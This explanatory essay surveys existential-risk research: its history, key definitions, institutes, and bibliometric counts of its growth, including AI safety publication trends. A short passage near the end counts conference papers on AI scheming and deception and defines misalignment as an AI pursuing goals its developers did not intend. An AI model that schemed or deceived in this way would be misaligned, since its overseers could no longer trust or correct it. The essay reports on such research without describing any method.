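# Trends in existential-risk research and advocacy: how much is produced, how much is new, and how much is acted on

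## How research on existential risk became a field

Existential-risk research is the study of threats that could wipe out humanity or seriously harm it on a global scale, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists had studied several of these hazards for decades before the field took shape in the early 2000s around a few philosophers and scientists. Existential-risk researchers study the hazards as one category, and ask which matter most and what people can do about them. They now disagree about whether the field still produces new ideas and whether anyone acts on the ideas it has.

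### The two kinds of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, such as the death of a large fraction of humanity, whether or not it threatens extinction. Existential risks are usually considered the most extreme global catastrophic risks.

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts a disaster as existential only if it would permanently destroy what humanity could become. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions of people, and most people would call it a global catastrophe, but it doesn't meet Bostrom's definition because the survivors could rebuild. He also classed a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A tyranny that covered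 the world and never fell would be existential, even if it killed few people.

Researchers have not agreed on how bad a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. In 2008, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote on a web page about its new book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that 10,000 deaths were too few and 10 million were enough, but it declined to fix a point in between. Later definitions set the threshold much higher. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) trace a widely used threshold of 10% of the world's population to a 2016 report. They also cite a 2022 proposal that requires the loss of 25% of the population and severe disruption of vital systems such as food. Covid-19 may qualify under the 2008 standard,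 since the upper estimates run to 20 million deaths, but it falls far short of the 10% threshold, which is now about 800 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 also fell short, killing at most 5.4% of the people then alive. The Black Death is the clearest case of a disaster that exceeded 10%.

The field's terms have also changed in meaning, which matters to anyone who tracks the field by searching for them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", the common abbreviation of "existential risk", to mean only extinction caused by AI.

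### Thought about extinction before 2002

Stories about the end of the world are as old as the Mesopotamian flood myth, but in those stories somebody survives, or life continues in an afterlife or a new cosmic cycle. The idea that natural causes could end humanity permanently is much younger. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field by two of its members, gives four reasons for the delay. First, naturalists doubted that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Second, until Darwin, most people saw humans as separate from the rest of nature. Third, religion supplied the accepted account of humanity's fate. Fourth, until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the slow running-down of the universe implied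 by the second law of thermodynamics.

Poets and novelists wrote about human extinction before scientists did. Lord Byron imagined a lifeless Earth in 1816, and in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) a plague and other disasters leave a single survivor. In an 1863 essay, Samuel Butler suggested that machines might cause human extinction by improving themselves. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, know of no earlier mention of this possibility. The geologist Alexander Winchell wrote in 1870 of the last man looking out over a frozen planet, and H. G. Wells published two essays on human extinction in the 1890s.

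Nuclear weapons made the subject a professional concern. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations soon dispelled that fear. Others in Chicago launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 1947 its cover carried the first Doomsday Clock, whose hands show how near the editors think the world is to destruction. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led two years later to the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War in contact and, as Beard and Bronson recount, contributed to the test-ban and non-proliferation treaties of the 1960s. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of "nuclear winter", in which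 soot from burning cities blocks out the sun and crops fail worldwide.

These scientists mostly worked on one danger at a time, but a few authors surveyed the whole range. Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was the first non-fiction book to do so. The philosopher John Leslie followed with *The End of the World* (1996), which contains the fullest defence of the "doomsday argument". Leslie asks readers to think of themselves as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion have lived so far. If the final total is 200 billion, a person alive today is near the middle of the sequence. If it is 100 trillion, that person is in the first 0.1%, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A random draw is 500 times likelier to land on any given place this early in the sequence if the total is the smaller one, so Leslie concludes that people underestimate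 the chance of an early end. Many researchers in the field accept arguments of this kind, though most people outside it do not.

The third of these surveys was *Our Final Century* (2003) by the cosmologist Martin Rees, who gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value, but grant that it drew a good deal of attention to the subject from the public and scholars.

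### A paper and a book supply the terms

Before Rees's book came out, Bostrom had introduced the field's central concept, existential risk, in a paper published in March 2002, when he was working at Yale. He had announced a draft in May 2001 on a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hold that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits.

"Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards", Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper, sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal "existential", meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".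 The paper then ranks hazards from nanotechnology to asteroids.

Under the second half of that definition, Bostrom would count it as an existential disaster if humanity stopped inventing things tomorrow and lived on in modest comfort for a million years, because people would never become the "posthumans" that advanced technology might allow. Someone who does not share his transhumanism has little reason to agree. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so gives less weight to disasters that would cause suffering across the planet. This criticism has some merit, but Bostrom had a practical reason for the high bar. Societies learn to handle ordinary disasters by trial and error, which is impossible when a disaster leaves no second try.

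The second term had a looser meaning from the start. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković (2008) defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage to human well-being worldwide. Their book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gathered 25 experts to write on natural disasters, nuclear war, terrorism, AI, totalitarian rule and other dangers. On its page about the book, the Future of Humanity Institute gave three reasons for treating such different risks as one field. People make the same errors of judgement whenever they think about rare disasters. An asteroid impact, a giant eruption and a nuclear war would all darken the sky, so research on one bears on the others. Somebody also has to compare the risks, because money and attention are scarce. The institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in the month the book was published. Anders Sandberg (2024), a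 researcher at the institute, recalls the conference in his memoir *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* as a milestone in building an academic community.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's development into three waves, each with its own values and methods. The first is the transhumanist wave of Bostrom and his circle. They combined the hope of a posthuman future with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better. They studied risks by cause, tracing the path from each trigger to the final disaster and looking for a place to interrupt it.

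The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good and that grew quickly after 2009. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The reasoning is partly arithmetic. Gowers points out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, since about eight billion people are alive. Longtermists also count people not yet born. Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another ten million years. With that figure, the same 0.1% reduction would save 500 billion lives in expectation, more than almost any other good deed could.

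Many philosophers reject this step because they deny that anyone owes anything to people who may never exist. Some also think that such an extreme conclusion counts against the reasoning behind it. The calculations still influenced donors, and effective altruists supported existing institutes and helped to found new ones. They also looked for risks that were neglected and tractable as well as important, which led many of them to AI and engineered pandemics, where fewer people were working than on nuclear war or climate change.

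Researchers from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy introduced the third, systems-based wave. They doubt that a catastrophe can be understood from its trigger, or hazard, alone, and they also study how exposed and vulnerable societies are. In a giant volcanic eruption, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure is the worldwide loss of sunlight, and the vulnerability is a food supply that fails without sunlight. A society with a fragile food supply might collapse after a much smaller shock. Most of these researchers are less interested in maximising the value of the far future, and some oppose that aim.

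The scheme is useful but has limits. Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, and their history ends in 2020. They also stress that no wave replaced the one before it and that many scholars moved between waves. The boundaries seem hard to apply consistently, since Sundaram and Mani, summarising the same history, put Bostrom's early papers in the second wave.

### The institutes

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with funding for three years. Sandberg recalls that early on it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough credits the institute with introducing the concept of existential risk, though Bostrom had published the concept three years before the institute opened.

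The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its farewell statement described growing administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the university referring to a "difficult decision" and praising the institute's contribution. By then AI companies, government agencies and other research centres had taken up many of the institute's questions, so its closure is poor evidence that the field is shrinking.

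Its nearest counterpart is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which dates from 2011 or 2012, depending on the account. In mid-2026 it was still open as one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, whose page *Professor S. M. Amadae* names Amadae as the centre's director. Oxford also gained a Global Priorities Institute in 2018, for philosophers and economists who study how to do the most good. Outside the universities, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute works on AI. Beard and Torres say that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2005, but Bostrom was already citing a text from its website in 2002. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Sundaram and Mani included all three in a list of the field's organisations in May 2025, but they also included the Future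 of Humanity Institute, which had closed a year earlier, so the list is weak evidence that an institute is still running.

New organisations continue to appear. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and given up research in mathematics, announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its advisory panel.

### Volume, novelty, advocacy and uptake

People who ask how the field is doing may have in mind its volume, novelty, advocacy or uptake, and a count of institutes measures only volume. Volume is the amount of research, measured in publications, researchers or organisations. Novelty is the rate at which ideas appear that nobody had stated before. Advocacy means public efforts to get people and governments to reduce the risks, such as campaigns, open letters and lobbying. Uptake is the use of research findings in policy, law, budgets or practice.

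The volume of research, its novelty, the advocacy around it, and its uptake can move in different directions. Imagine a small field whose members study how to feed people after a volcanic eruption dims the sun. In its first year they publish ten papers, four of which contain a new idea, and campaigners collect a million signatures for a world food reserve. No government responds. Ten years later the researchers publish sixty papers a year, only one of which contains a new idea. The campaign has ended, but that year three governments build grain stores to a design from one of the original ten papers.

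People who argue about trends in existential-risk research are often looking at different quantities, so the three main views could all be correct. Some observers look at volume and say the field is flourishing, because publications have multiplied since the early 2000s. Others look at novelty and say the founders found the major ideas early and later researchers have mostly refined them. A third group looks at uptake and says the field has enough ideas but people aren't acting on them.

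## The case that research has grown since 2000

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough count of the field's publications in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They found about 10 documents from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. Jehn, who led the review, works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to keep people fed after a global catastrophe.

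Critics of the field also accept that it has grown. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, attacks the field's definitions and methods but calls it "a field on the rise" and notes that its institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. Kemp is also one of Jehn's co-authors, so his agreement adds little independent support. It is less certain how fast the field has grown and what the rising count measures.

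### How Jehn and colleagues built their count

The team began with OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. On 3 July 2024 they downloaded all 3,437 documents that contained "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where OpenAlex had it, full text. They chose these phrases to follow research explicitly presented as part of the field. They acknowledge that the body of research relevant to such risks is much larger.

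Many of the 3,437 documents had nothing to do with threats to humanity, so the team sorted them by subject using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite many of the same sources. Two papers that share six references on nuclear winter are probably both about nuclear winter, even if their titles have no word in common.

Simply counting shared references would exaggerate some similarities. A paper on asteroids and a paper on AI may both cite Bostrom's 2002 paper for its definition of existential risk and have nothing else in common. The team therefore used fractional counting, which divides the weight of each shared reference by the number of times the whole collection cites it. A shared reference that 200 documents cite adds 1/200 to the strength of the link between two documents, while one that only those two cite adds 1/2.

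A program called VOSviewer then divided the network into clusters, which are groups of documents more strongly linked to each other than chance would produce. The team removed the documents with no links to the main group, which were about half of the total. They also removed documents that shared only one reference with the rest, and clusters of five documents or fewer.

Jehn and his eight co-authors each read the titles and abstracts and independently described every cluster. They dropped eight clusters that a majority judged irrelevant, such as those in which "existential risk" referred to a person's illness. Each then took one to three of the remaining clusters and read the main documents, and the team dropped three more small clusters with very little relevant material. Ten clusters remained, with 1,105 documents, about a third of the original number.

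The count of 1,105 includes some irrelevant documents because the team accepted or rejected whole clusters during screening. Most papers in the pandemics cluster, for instance, use "existential risk" loosely for the danger of disease. The coupling step also excluded some relevant work, including Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI and several introductory books, which the team found by searching the unconnected documents by hand. Some of these works may have been excluded only because OpenAlex had no proper reference list for them. The team discussed them in the review but left them out of the clusters, so the count omits them.

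The journal published the referees' reports alongside Jehn and colleagues' preprint, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024). One referee called the methods solid but warned that another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results, because so much depended on the researchers' judgement. According to the affiliations listed on the paper, five of the nine researchers work at ALLFED or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They know the literature well but have some reason to want the field to look established. The team has published its data and code, so a sceptic can check the work.

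### What they found

The yearly number of documents rose about fifteenfold between 2010 and 2023, with one clear dip in 2020. World output of scientific papers did not dip that year. Jehn and colleagues suggest Covid-19 as the cause, because the pandemics cluster gained documents in 2020 while every other cluster shrank or stood still. They suggest that some researchers switched to writing about pandemics and others put their papers aside to help outside universities. They point to a similar pattern in the life sciences, where papers on Covid-19 multiplied in 2020 and papers on all other topics declined. The explanation is plausible, but the team inferred it from cluster totals and did not trace what individual researchers did. The literature is small enough that a few dozen delayed papers could have caused the dip.

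The range of topics also widened. From 2000 to 2010, work on basic concepts and on governance made up most of the literature. Since then, research has spread more evenly across subjects such as climate change, pandemics and biotechnology, though AI has the largest share. A cluster on food security appeared in 2015 with two papers. One compared the cost-effectiveness of foods that people could produce without normal harvests, and the other mapped ways to make the food supply more resilient. Most later papers in the cluster build on these two.

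Those who think the field is flourishing find this spread as encouraging as the totals, since it shows researchers moving from definitions to practical problems. Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is now firmly established. However, it still has no journal of its own. *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish the most papers, but *Futures* appears only in the cluster of foundational texts, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk.

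A small group of authors produces much of the work. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published the most documents, and a few people wrote most of the documents in both the foundational and food-security clusters. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of publications. About three-quarters of authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. Because so few people write so much of the research, a topic can start with a single new institute and could end if one closed.

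Jehn had already published a simpler ranking under his forum name. *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (FJehn, 2023) counted names in an existing bibliography, and Baum and Denkenberger came first there too. Readers raised objections that apply to any count of this kind. One argued that the ranking mostly reflected accidents of formatting and tagging, since it made the University of Louisville the fifth most productive organisation, apparently because of one prolific researcher. Others complained that it ignored how important the papers were. Jehn replied that the list gave a fair picture of what people in the field consider part of it, but conceded that it undercounted some authors. For example, the bibliography contained only one paper by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone.

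### How fast is the growth?

A rise from 10 documents to 150 in 13 years corresponds to a constant growth rate of about 23% a year (15^(1/13) − 1), which doubles output every 3.3 years.

The growth rate depends heavily on the 2010 count, which Jehn and colleagues give only as "around" 10. If the true count was 5, output grew 30% a year and doubled every 2.6 years. If it was 20, output grew 17% a year and doubled every 4.5 years. An error of five documents in the 2023 count hardly matters, since either 145 or 155 would still give about 23%.

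The percentage growth rate probably was not constant. Growth of 23% every year would have produced about 750 documents from 2010 to 2023. If the yearly figures and the total of 1,105 cover the same documents, about 350 are left over, and the years before 2010, when few documents appeared, and the first half of 2024 can hardly account for all of them. If output had instead risen by about 11 documents each year, the sum for 2010 to 2023 would be 1,120, slightly more than the total. The true path probably lies between the two, with faster percentage growth in the early 2010s and slower growth since.

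Science as a whole also grew in this period, by roughly 5% a year. At that rate, ten documents would have become 19 by 2023, so general growth explains little of the rise. Comparing existential risk with other individual topics is a harder test, because people tend to write bibliometric studies of topics that are growing fast. *Mapping the Climate-Health Evidence Base (2007-2023)* (2026) puts growth in research on climate and health at about 10% a year, and the *Review of the EU ETS Literature* (2024) puts growth in papers on the European Union's emissions trading system at 13%. Existential-risk research grew faster than both, but more slowly than quantum machine learning, a young technical subject. Researchers published nearly eighteen times as many papers on quantum machine learning in 2023 as in 2015, according to *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025).

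| Literature | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum machine learning (*Quantum Machine Learning*) | 2015–2023 | about 43% | 1.9 years |
| Existential-risk research (Jehn and colleagues) | 2010–2023 | about 23% | 3.3 years |
| EU emissions trading (*Review of the EU ETS Literature*) | 2004–2024 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Climate and health (*Mapping the Climate-Health Evidence Base (2007-2023)*) | 2007–2023 | about 10% | 7.3 years |

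A small field can grow by a high percentage while adding few papers. The climate and health literature gained about 1,300 records in an average year, roughly nine times what existential-risk researchers published in their most productive year.

### A bibliography that volunteers screened by hand

An older count suggests much slower growth. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, a 2020 paper by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes a bibliography called The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). The team searched Scopus, a commercial catalogue made up mainly of journal articles, for nearly thirty terms, including "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of the world". Volunteers then read the titles and abstracts and marked a publication as relevant if it dealt with a risk that could kill at least about 10 million people, destroy civilisation or end the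 human species, whether or not it used the phrase "existential risk". They left out works about art, fiction and religion.

By the end of August 2018, 51 people had judged 10,001 publications, and at least one reader had found 2,313 of them relevant. Of the 5,961 publications that two or more people assessed, at least one reader found 1,722 relevant, but at least two readers found only 628 relevant. The measured size of the field therefore changes almost threefold depending on whether one or two readers must find a publication relevant. Readers agreed far more often on which publications were irrelevant.

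Shackelford and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of relevant publications per year. The curve gives roughly 60 for 2000, 100 for 2010 and 130 for 2017, which is growth of about 5% a year, no faster than science in general. They also mention a rapid increase after 2000 and a "rapid decrease after 2010", which their smooth curve would hide. Jehn and colleagues write that Shackelford's bibliography shows the same upward trend as their own data. Shackelford's 2020 paper doesn't support that claim, although volunteers have kept adding to the bibliography and Jehn's team may have used a later version.

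The two results differ at least partly because they measure different things. For 2010, the TERRA curve gives about 100 relevant publications, while Jehn and colleagues found about 10 documents that used either of their phrases and survived their filters. TERRA's volunteers could include a paper on asteroid impacts or nuclear winter even if its author had never heard the term "existential risk". Most likely, research on dangers of this size grew slowly up to 2017, while the number of researchers who describe their work in the field's own terms grew quickly. The TERRA curve also stops too early to settle the matter, since more than half of the rise that Jehn and colleagues found probably came after 2017.

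### Dung beetles and human extinction

The field's best-known statistic shows how much the choice of search term matters. In 2013 Nick Bostrom published a bar chart of how many papers Scopus listed on several topics in August 2012. As described in *Endgame Philosophy*, the chart showed about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Bostrom presented this as a sign of how little attention scholars gave a vital subject, and his colleague Anders Sandberg later repeated the comparison.

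In February 2019, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum checked a claim by Sandberg that Vox had quoted, and published the results as *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* A Google Scholar search for work published since 2018 returned 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction", or 940 when the search also included "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". The resulting ratios, about 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, are lower than the ratio of at least 18 to 1 in Bostrom's chart, but they do not show that extinction research was catching up, because the new search used a different database and period, and the 2 to 1 ratio also used different phrases.

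Adding supervolcanoes, asteroid detection and gamma-ray bursts raised the total for risks to humanity to 1,180. When the forum member then excluded entries that Google Scholar labels as citations, the beetle results fell to 1,080 while the risk results barely changed, so the risk results were ahead. Checking a sample of the papers put beetles ahead again, because all the beetle papers were about beetles but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with threats to humanity. Shortening "global catastrophic risk" to "catastrophic risk" also raised the total, but insurers use the shorter phrase for hurricanes and droughts.

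Repeating Bostrom's search in the same database is a fairer test of the trend. *Endgame Philosophy* reports such a search from March 2020, which found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. Both numbers had more than doubled since Bostrom's search, but there were still 21 papers on dung beetles for every one on human extinction. In JSTOR, a library of mostly humanities and social science texts, "human extinction" produced 66,809 results, more than "genocide" did. The search tool probably counted any text that contained both words somewhere. "Existential risk" produced only a little over 100 results in each of the two databases.

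The TERRA volunteers tried to count publications about existential risk, rather than only those containing a particular phrase, as all of these searches did. By August 2018 they had found 2,313 relevant publications in Scopus, more than the 2,103 that Scopus listed for dung beetles a year and a half later. Shackelford and colleagues had Bostrom's comparison with dung beetle research in mind when they called the existential-risk literature voluminous.

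### What the two phrases let in and leave out

Jehn's count has the weaknesses of any phrase search, though the screening reduces them. "Existential risk" is the more troublesome phrase, because people also use it for threats to a company, an industry or a single life. If this loose use spreads, the count rises without any new research on threats to humanity. The TERRA data suggest that it has spread. According to the fitted curves, the yearly number of publications matching the search terms roughly tripled between 2000 and 2017, while the number of relevant ones little more than doubled. To avoid this ambiguity, Jehn and colleagues recommend naming the field "global catastrophic risk", a phrase that nearly everyone uses in the sense Bostrom and Ćirković gave it in 2008.

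Loose usage cannot explain the whole rise, though. Even if two-thirds of the documents from 2023 were irrelevant and all those from 2010 were relevant, the field would have grown from 10 documents to 50, or 13% a year, as fast as the literature on emissions trading.

A phrase search also counts papers that argue the risk is imaginary or exaggerated. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) re-examines two publications that predict disaster from superintelligent AI and rejects their reasoning. It would add as much to the total as a paper supporting the prediction. Counting both is reasonable when measuring volume, because an argument against a risk is also research about it, but a rising count is not evidence that more scholars are worried.

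The search covered full texts only where OpenAlex had them, which is probably more often for recent papers than for older ones. If so, a passing mention from 2022 was more likely to be counted than one from 2009, which would make growth look faster than it was.

Other errors make the field look smaller than it is. Researchers who study narrow technical questions often see no reason to mention the larger subject. Jehn co-wrote a study of whether seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, and his search missed it because it contains neither phrase. The search also missed much of the research on nuclear winter, because researchers in that area had their own terms and community long before Bostrom's paper. As a field matures, more of its work is likely to be specialised, so a count based on general labels may understate recent growth.

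Academic catalogues also miss most of what researchers publish informally. People who study the safety of advanced AI often post their results on the AI Alignment Forum, and many others in the field write on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite an attempt to collect AI research from many sources, in which only a small fraction of the work had appeared through traditional academic channels. These omissions lower the counted total, but their effect on the trend is unknown because nobody has measured whether the informal share has grown or shrunk.

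The early part of the series undercounts research because the search terms were new, and screening cannot correct this. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in its current sense in 2002, and "global catastrophic risk" was not in general use before 2008. A search for these phrases will mostly miss John Leslie's 1996 book and the nuclear-winter papers of the 1980s, however relevant they are. The count therefore starts near zero, which makes later growth look very large in percentage terms. In 2010, the base year for the 23% figure, "global catastrophic risk" had been in general use for only two years.

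### What citations add

A count of publications gives a founding text the same weight as a paper that mentions existential risk once. Citations show which works other researchers use. One referee of Jehn's preprint wanted to know which writings had been most influential, and considered this more relevant than who had published most.

The published review lists three works as standing out for their citations and OpenAlex relevance scores: Bostrom's 2002 paper, the book he edited with Ćirković in 2008, and *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord compares the main threats to humanity. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of them. None of these works is by Baum or Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors, so quantity and influence differ.

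Citation totals favour older works, partly because they have had more time to be cited. If the field had grown at a steady 23%, about 740 later documents could have cited a 2010 paper by the end of 2023, compared with about 370 for a 2020 paper and 150 for a 2022 paper. The review by Jehn and colleagues has four citations in Scopus, according to Leuphana University's catalogue, which reflects its publication date of July 2025 more than its quality.

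Early works also gain citations out of habit, because once a paper becomes the standard reference for a term, later authors copy the citation from one another. Researchers in most branches of the field cite the foundational texts, and Jehn and colleagues think they do so mainly for definitions. An agronomist who cites Bostrom for the meaning of "existential risk" may not have used any of his arguments.

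Comparing each work only with others of the same age corrects for older works having had longer to collect citations, but works used as standard references still have an advantage. Jehn's team used both normalised and raw citation figures to choose which documents to read closely. Citation totals also do not measure whether a work contained a new idea. Researchers have devised other measures for that, such as the disruption index.

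### After 2023

Jehn and colleagues downloaded their data in July 2024, so 2023 is the last full year in their series. No published count appears to extend it with the same method. Anyone could rerun the search, but the new figures would not be strictly comparable with the old ones because the contents of OpenAlex change. In November 2026, KB, a German network for bibliometric research, launched a dashboard to track how coverage differs between OpenAlex and Scopus and between successive versions of the databases (KB 2026).

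The later evidence is patchy. *AI going rogue?* (2026), an announcement by the research group Human-IST, describes a review by Jascha Bareis and his team of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, taken from Scopus and Web of Science. The number is low partly because the review covers only one risk and only peer-reviewed work, and a single total cannot show whether output is rising or falling.

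There is some reason to expect a decline outside AI. In July 2025 Jehn posted a summary of his team's review, also titled *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. A comment below it describes the paper as "a bit like a requiem to the field". It says that a large part of the money for research on global catastrophes now goes to AI, that researchers on other risks are worried about the future, and that ALLFED is having to cut many of its programmes. The comment is based on conversations with colleagues, not on measurement. But ALLFED's researchers wrote much of the food-security literature, so the cuts could reduce the number of papers on risks other than AI within a few years, even if growing interest in AI keeps the total rising.

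## How much of the growth is research on AI

Only about a quarter of the publications that use the field's own terms deal mainly with AI. The share matters because if most new publications were about AI, the field's growth would be poor evidence that research on nuclear war or pandemics is also thriving. AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, has grown faster than these publications, but most of it is done outside existential-risk research and much of it has little to do with catastrophe.

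### AI's share of the existential-risk literature

Jehn and colleagues found that AI was the main subject of around a quarter of each year's documents, with climate change a close second. The proportions have changed little since 2010, so AI and the other subjects must have grown at similar rates. If AI made up a quarter of the 10 documents from 2010 and of the 150 from 2023, the number of AI documents rose from two or three to about 38. Documents on other subjects rose from seven or eight to about 112, accounting for three-quarters of the total increase.

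This estimate probably exaggerates how much the other subjects grew. The clusters on pandemics, transhumanism and biotechnology contain many papers that barely touch on global catastrophe, and nearly every cluster includes some discussion of AI. The count also leaves out forum posts, many of which are about AI. But the AI cluster also contains papers barely related to global catastrophe, including some on whether machines should have legal personhood.

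Jehn and colleagues also write that the field's attention to AI has grown over time. That is hard to reconcile with a stable share, unless the attention grew in the other clusters or in work their search missed.

### The Observatory's count of articles

The largest count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a group at Georgetown University that tracks scientific publishing. Its report *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 articles on the subject from 2017 to 2022, around 2% of all AI research. Yearly output grew by 315% over the period, or about 33% a year. The Observatory's *The state of global AI research* reported growth of 104% in research on language processing and 54% in robotics.

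An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 articles and growth of 312%. Safety's share of AI research was still about 2%. Both shares are six-year averages, so they don't show any rise within the period.

The newest data run from 2019 to 2024. The Observatory lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, which it puts at 21% of the total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million, so safety's share is now around 3%. Nine countries appear in the Observatory's top ten for both safety research and AI research overall, and safety research grew faster in all nine. In China, for example, safety research grew by 365% and all AI research by 119%.

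The apparent rise from 2% to 3% may partly reflect changes in the database. The previous edition attributed about 13,500 of its 45,000 articles (30%) to American authors. The new edition attributes fewer to them, although it covers a later period and American output was growing. The Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved data on authors' affiliations, which could explain the drop.

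The Observatory's page *How we define AI safety* defines the subject as research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. Under this definition, papers on keeping AI under human control and papers on racial bias in credit scoring both count. The definition also covers explainability, or making an AI system's decisions understandable to people.

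Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. The Observatory then wrote rules to imitate their judgements and trained a program on the results to sort the rest. The Observatory acknowledges that the program makes mistakes and calls its figures estimates. It deliberately chose a broad definition of AI safety, and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that people in the field disagree about whether the term should cover more than existential risks.

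### Papers at the three main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 study used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at these conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. Its safety category centres on the most advanced AI systems and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This category is narrower than the Observatory's because fairness and explainability have their own categories.

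| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 41-fold between 2019 and 2024. The conferences accepted 3.3 times as many papers in 2024 as in 2019, and safety's share of them was 12.5 times as large (3.3 × 12.5 ≈ 41). If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 30 safety papers in 2024 instead of 370.

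On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums, larger conferences account for about a third of the increase and safety's larger share of the papers for two-thirds. The split is almost the same for 2019 to 2025, when the number of safety papers rose 83-fold. There were only nine safety papers in 2019, so misclassifying a few would change these multiples a lot. From 2020 to 2025, the number rose 29-fold, and larger conferences still account for only a little over a third of that rise.

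Most of these papers are about making today's AI systems more understandable, obedient or robust. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Only 55 test for dangerous capabilities, 34 deal with scheming and deception by AI, and three concern biological risks. The classification has no score for relevance to existential risk because its creators found that language models judge this poorly.

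### Staff at AI safety organisations

The third measure is the number of people working on AI safety. One analyst estimated that there were about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same analyst estimated about 1,100 in September 2025, with 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work. These estimates imply growth of about 40% a year.

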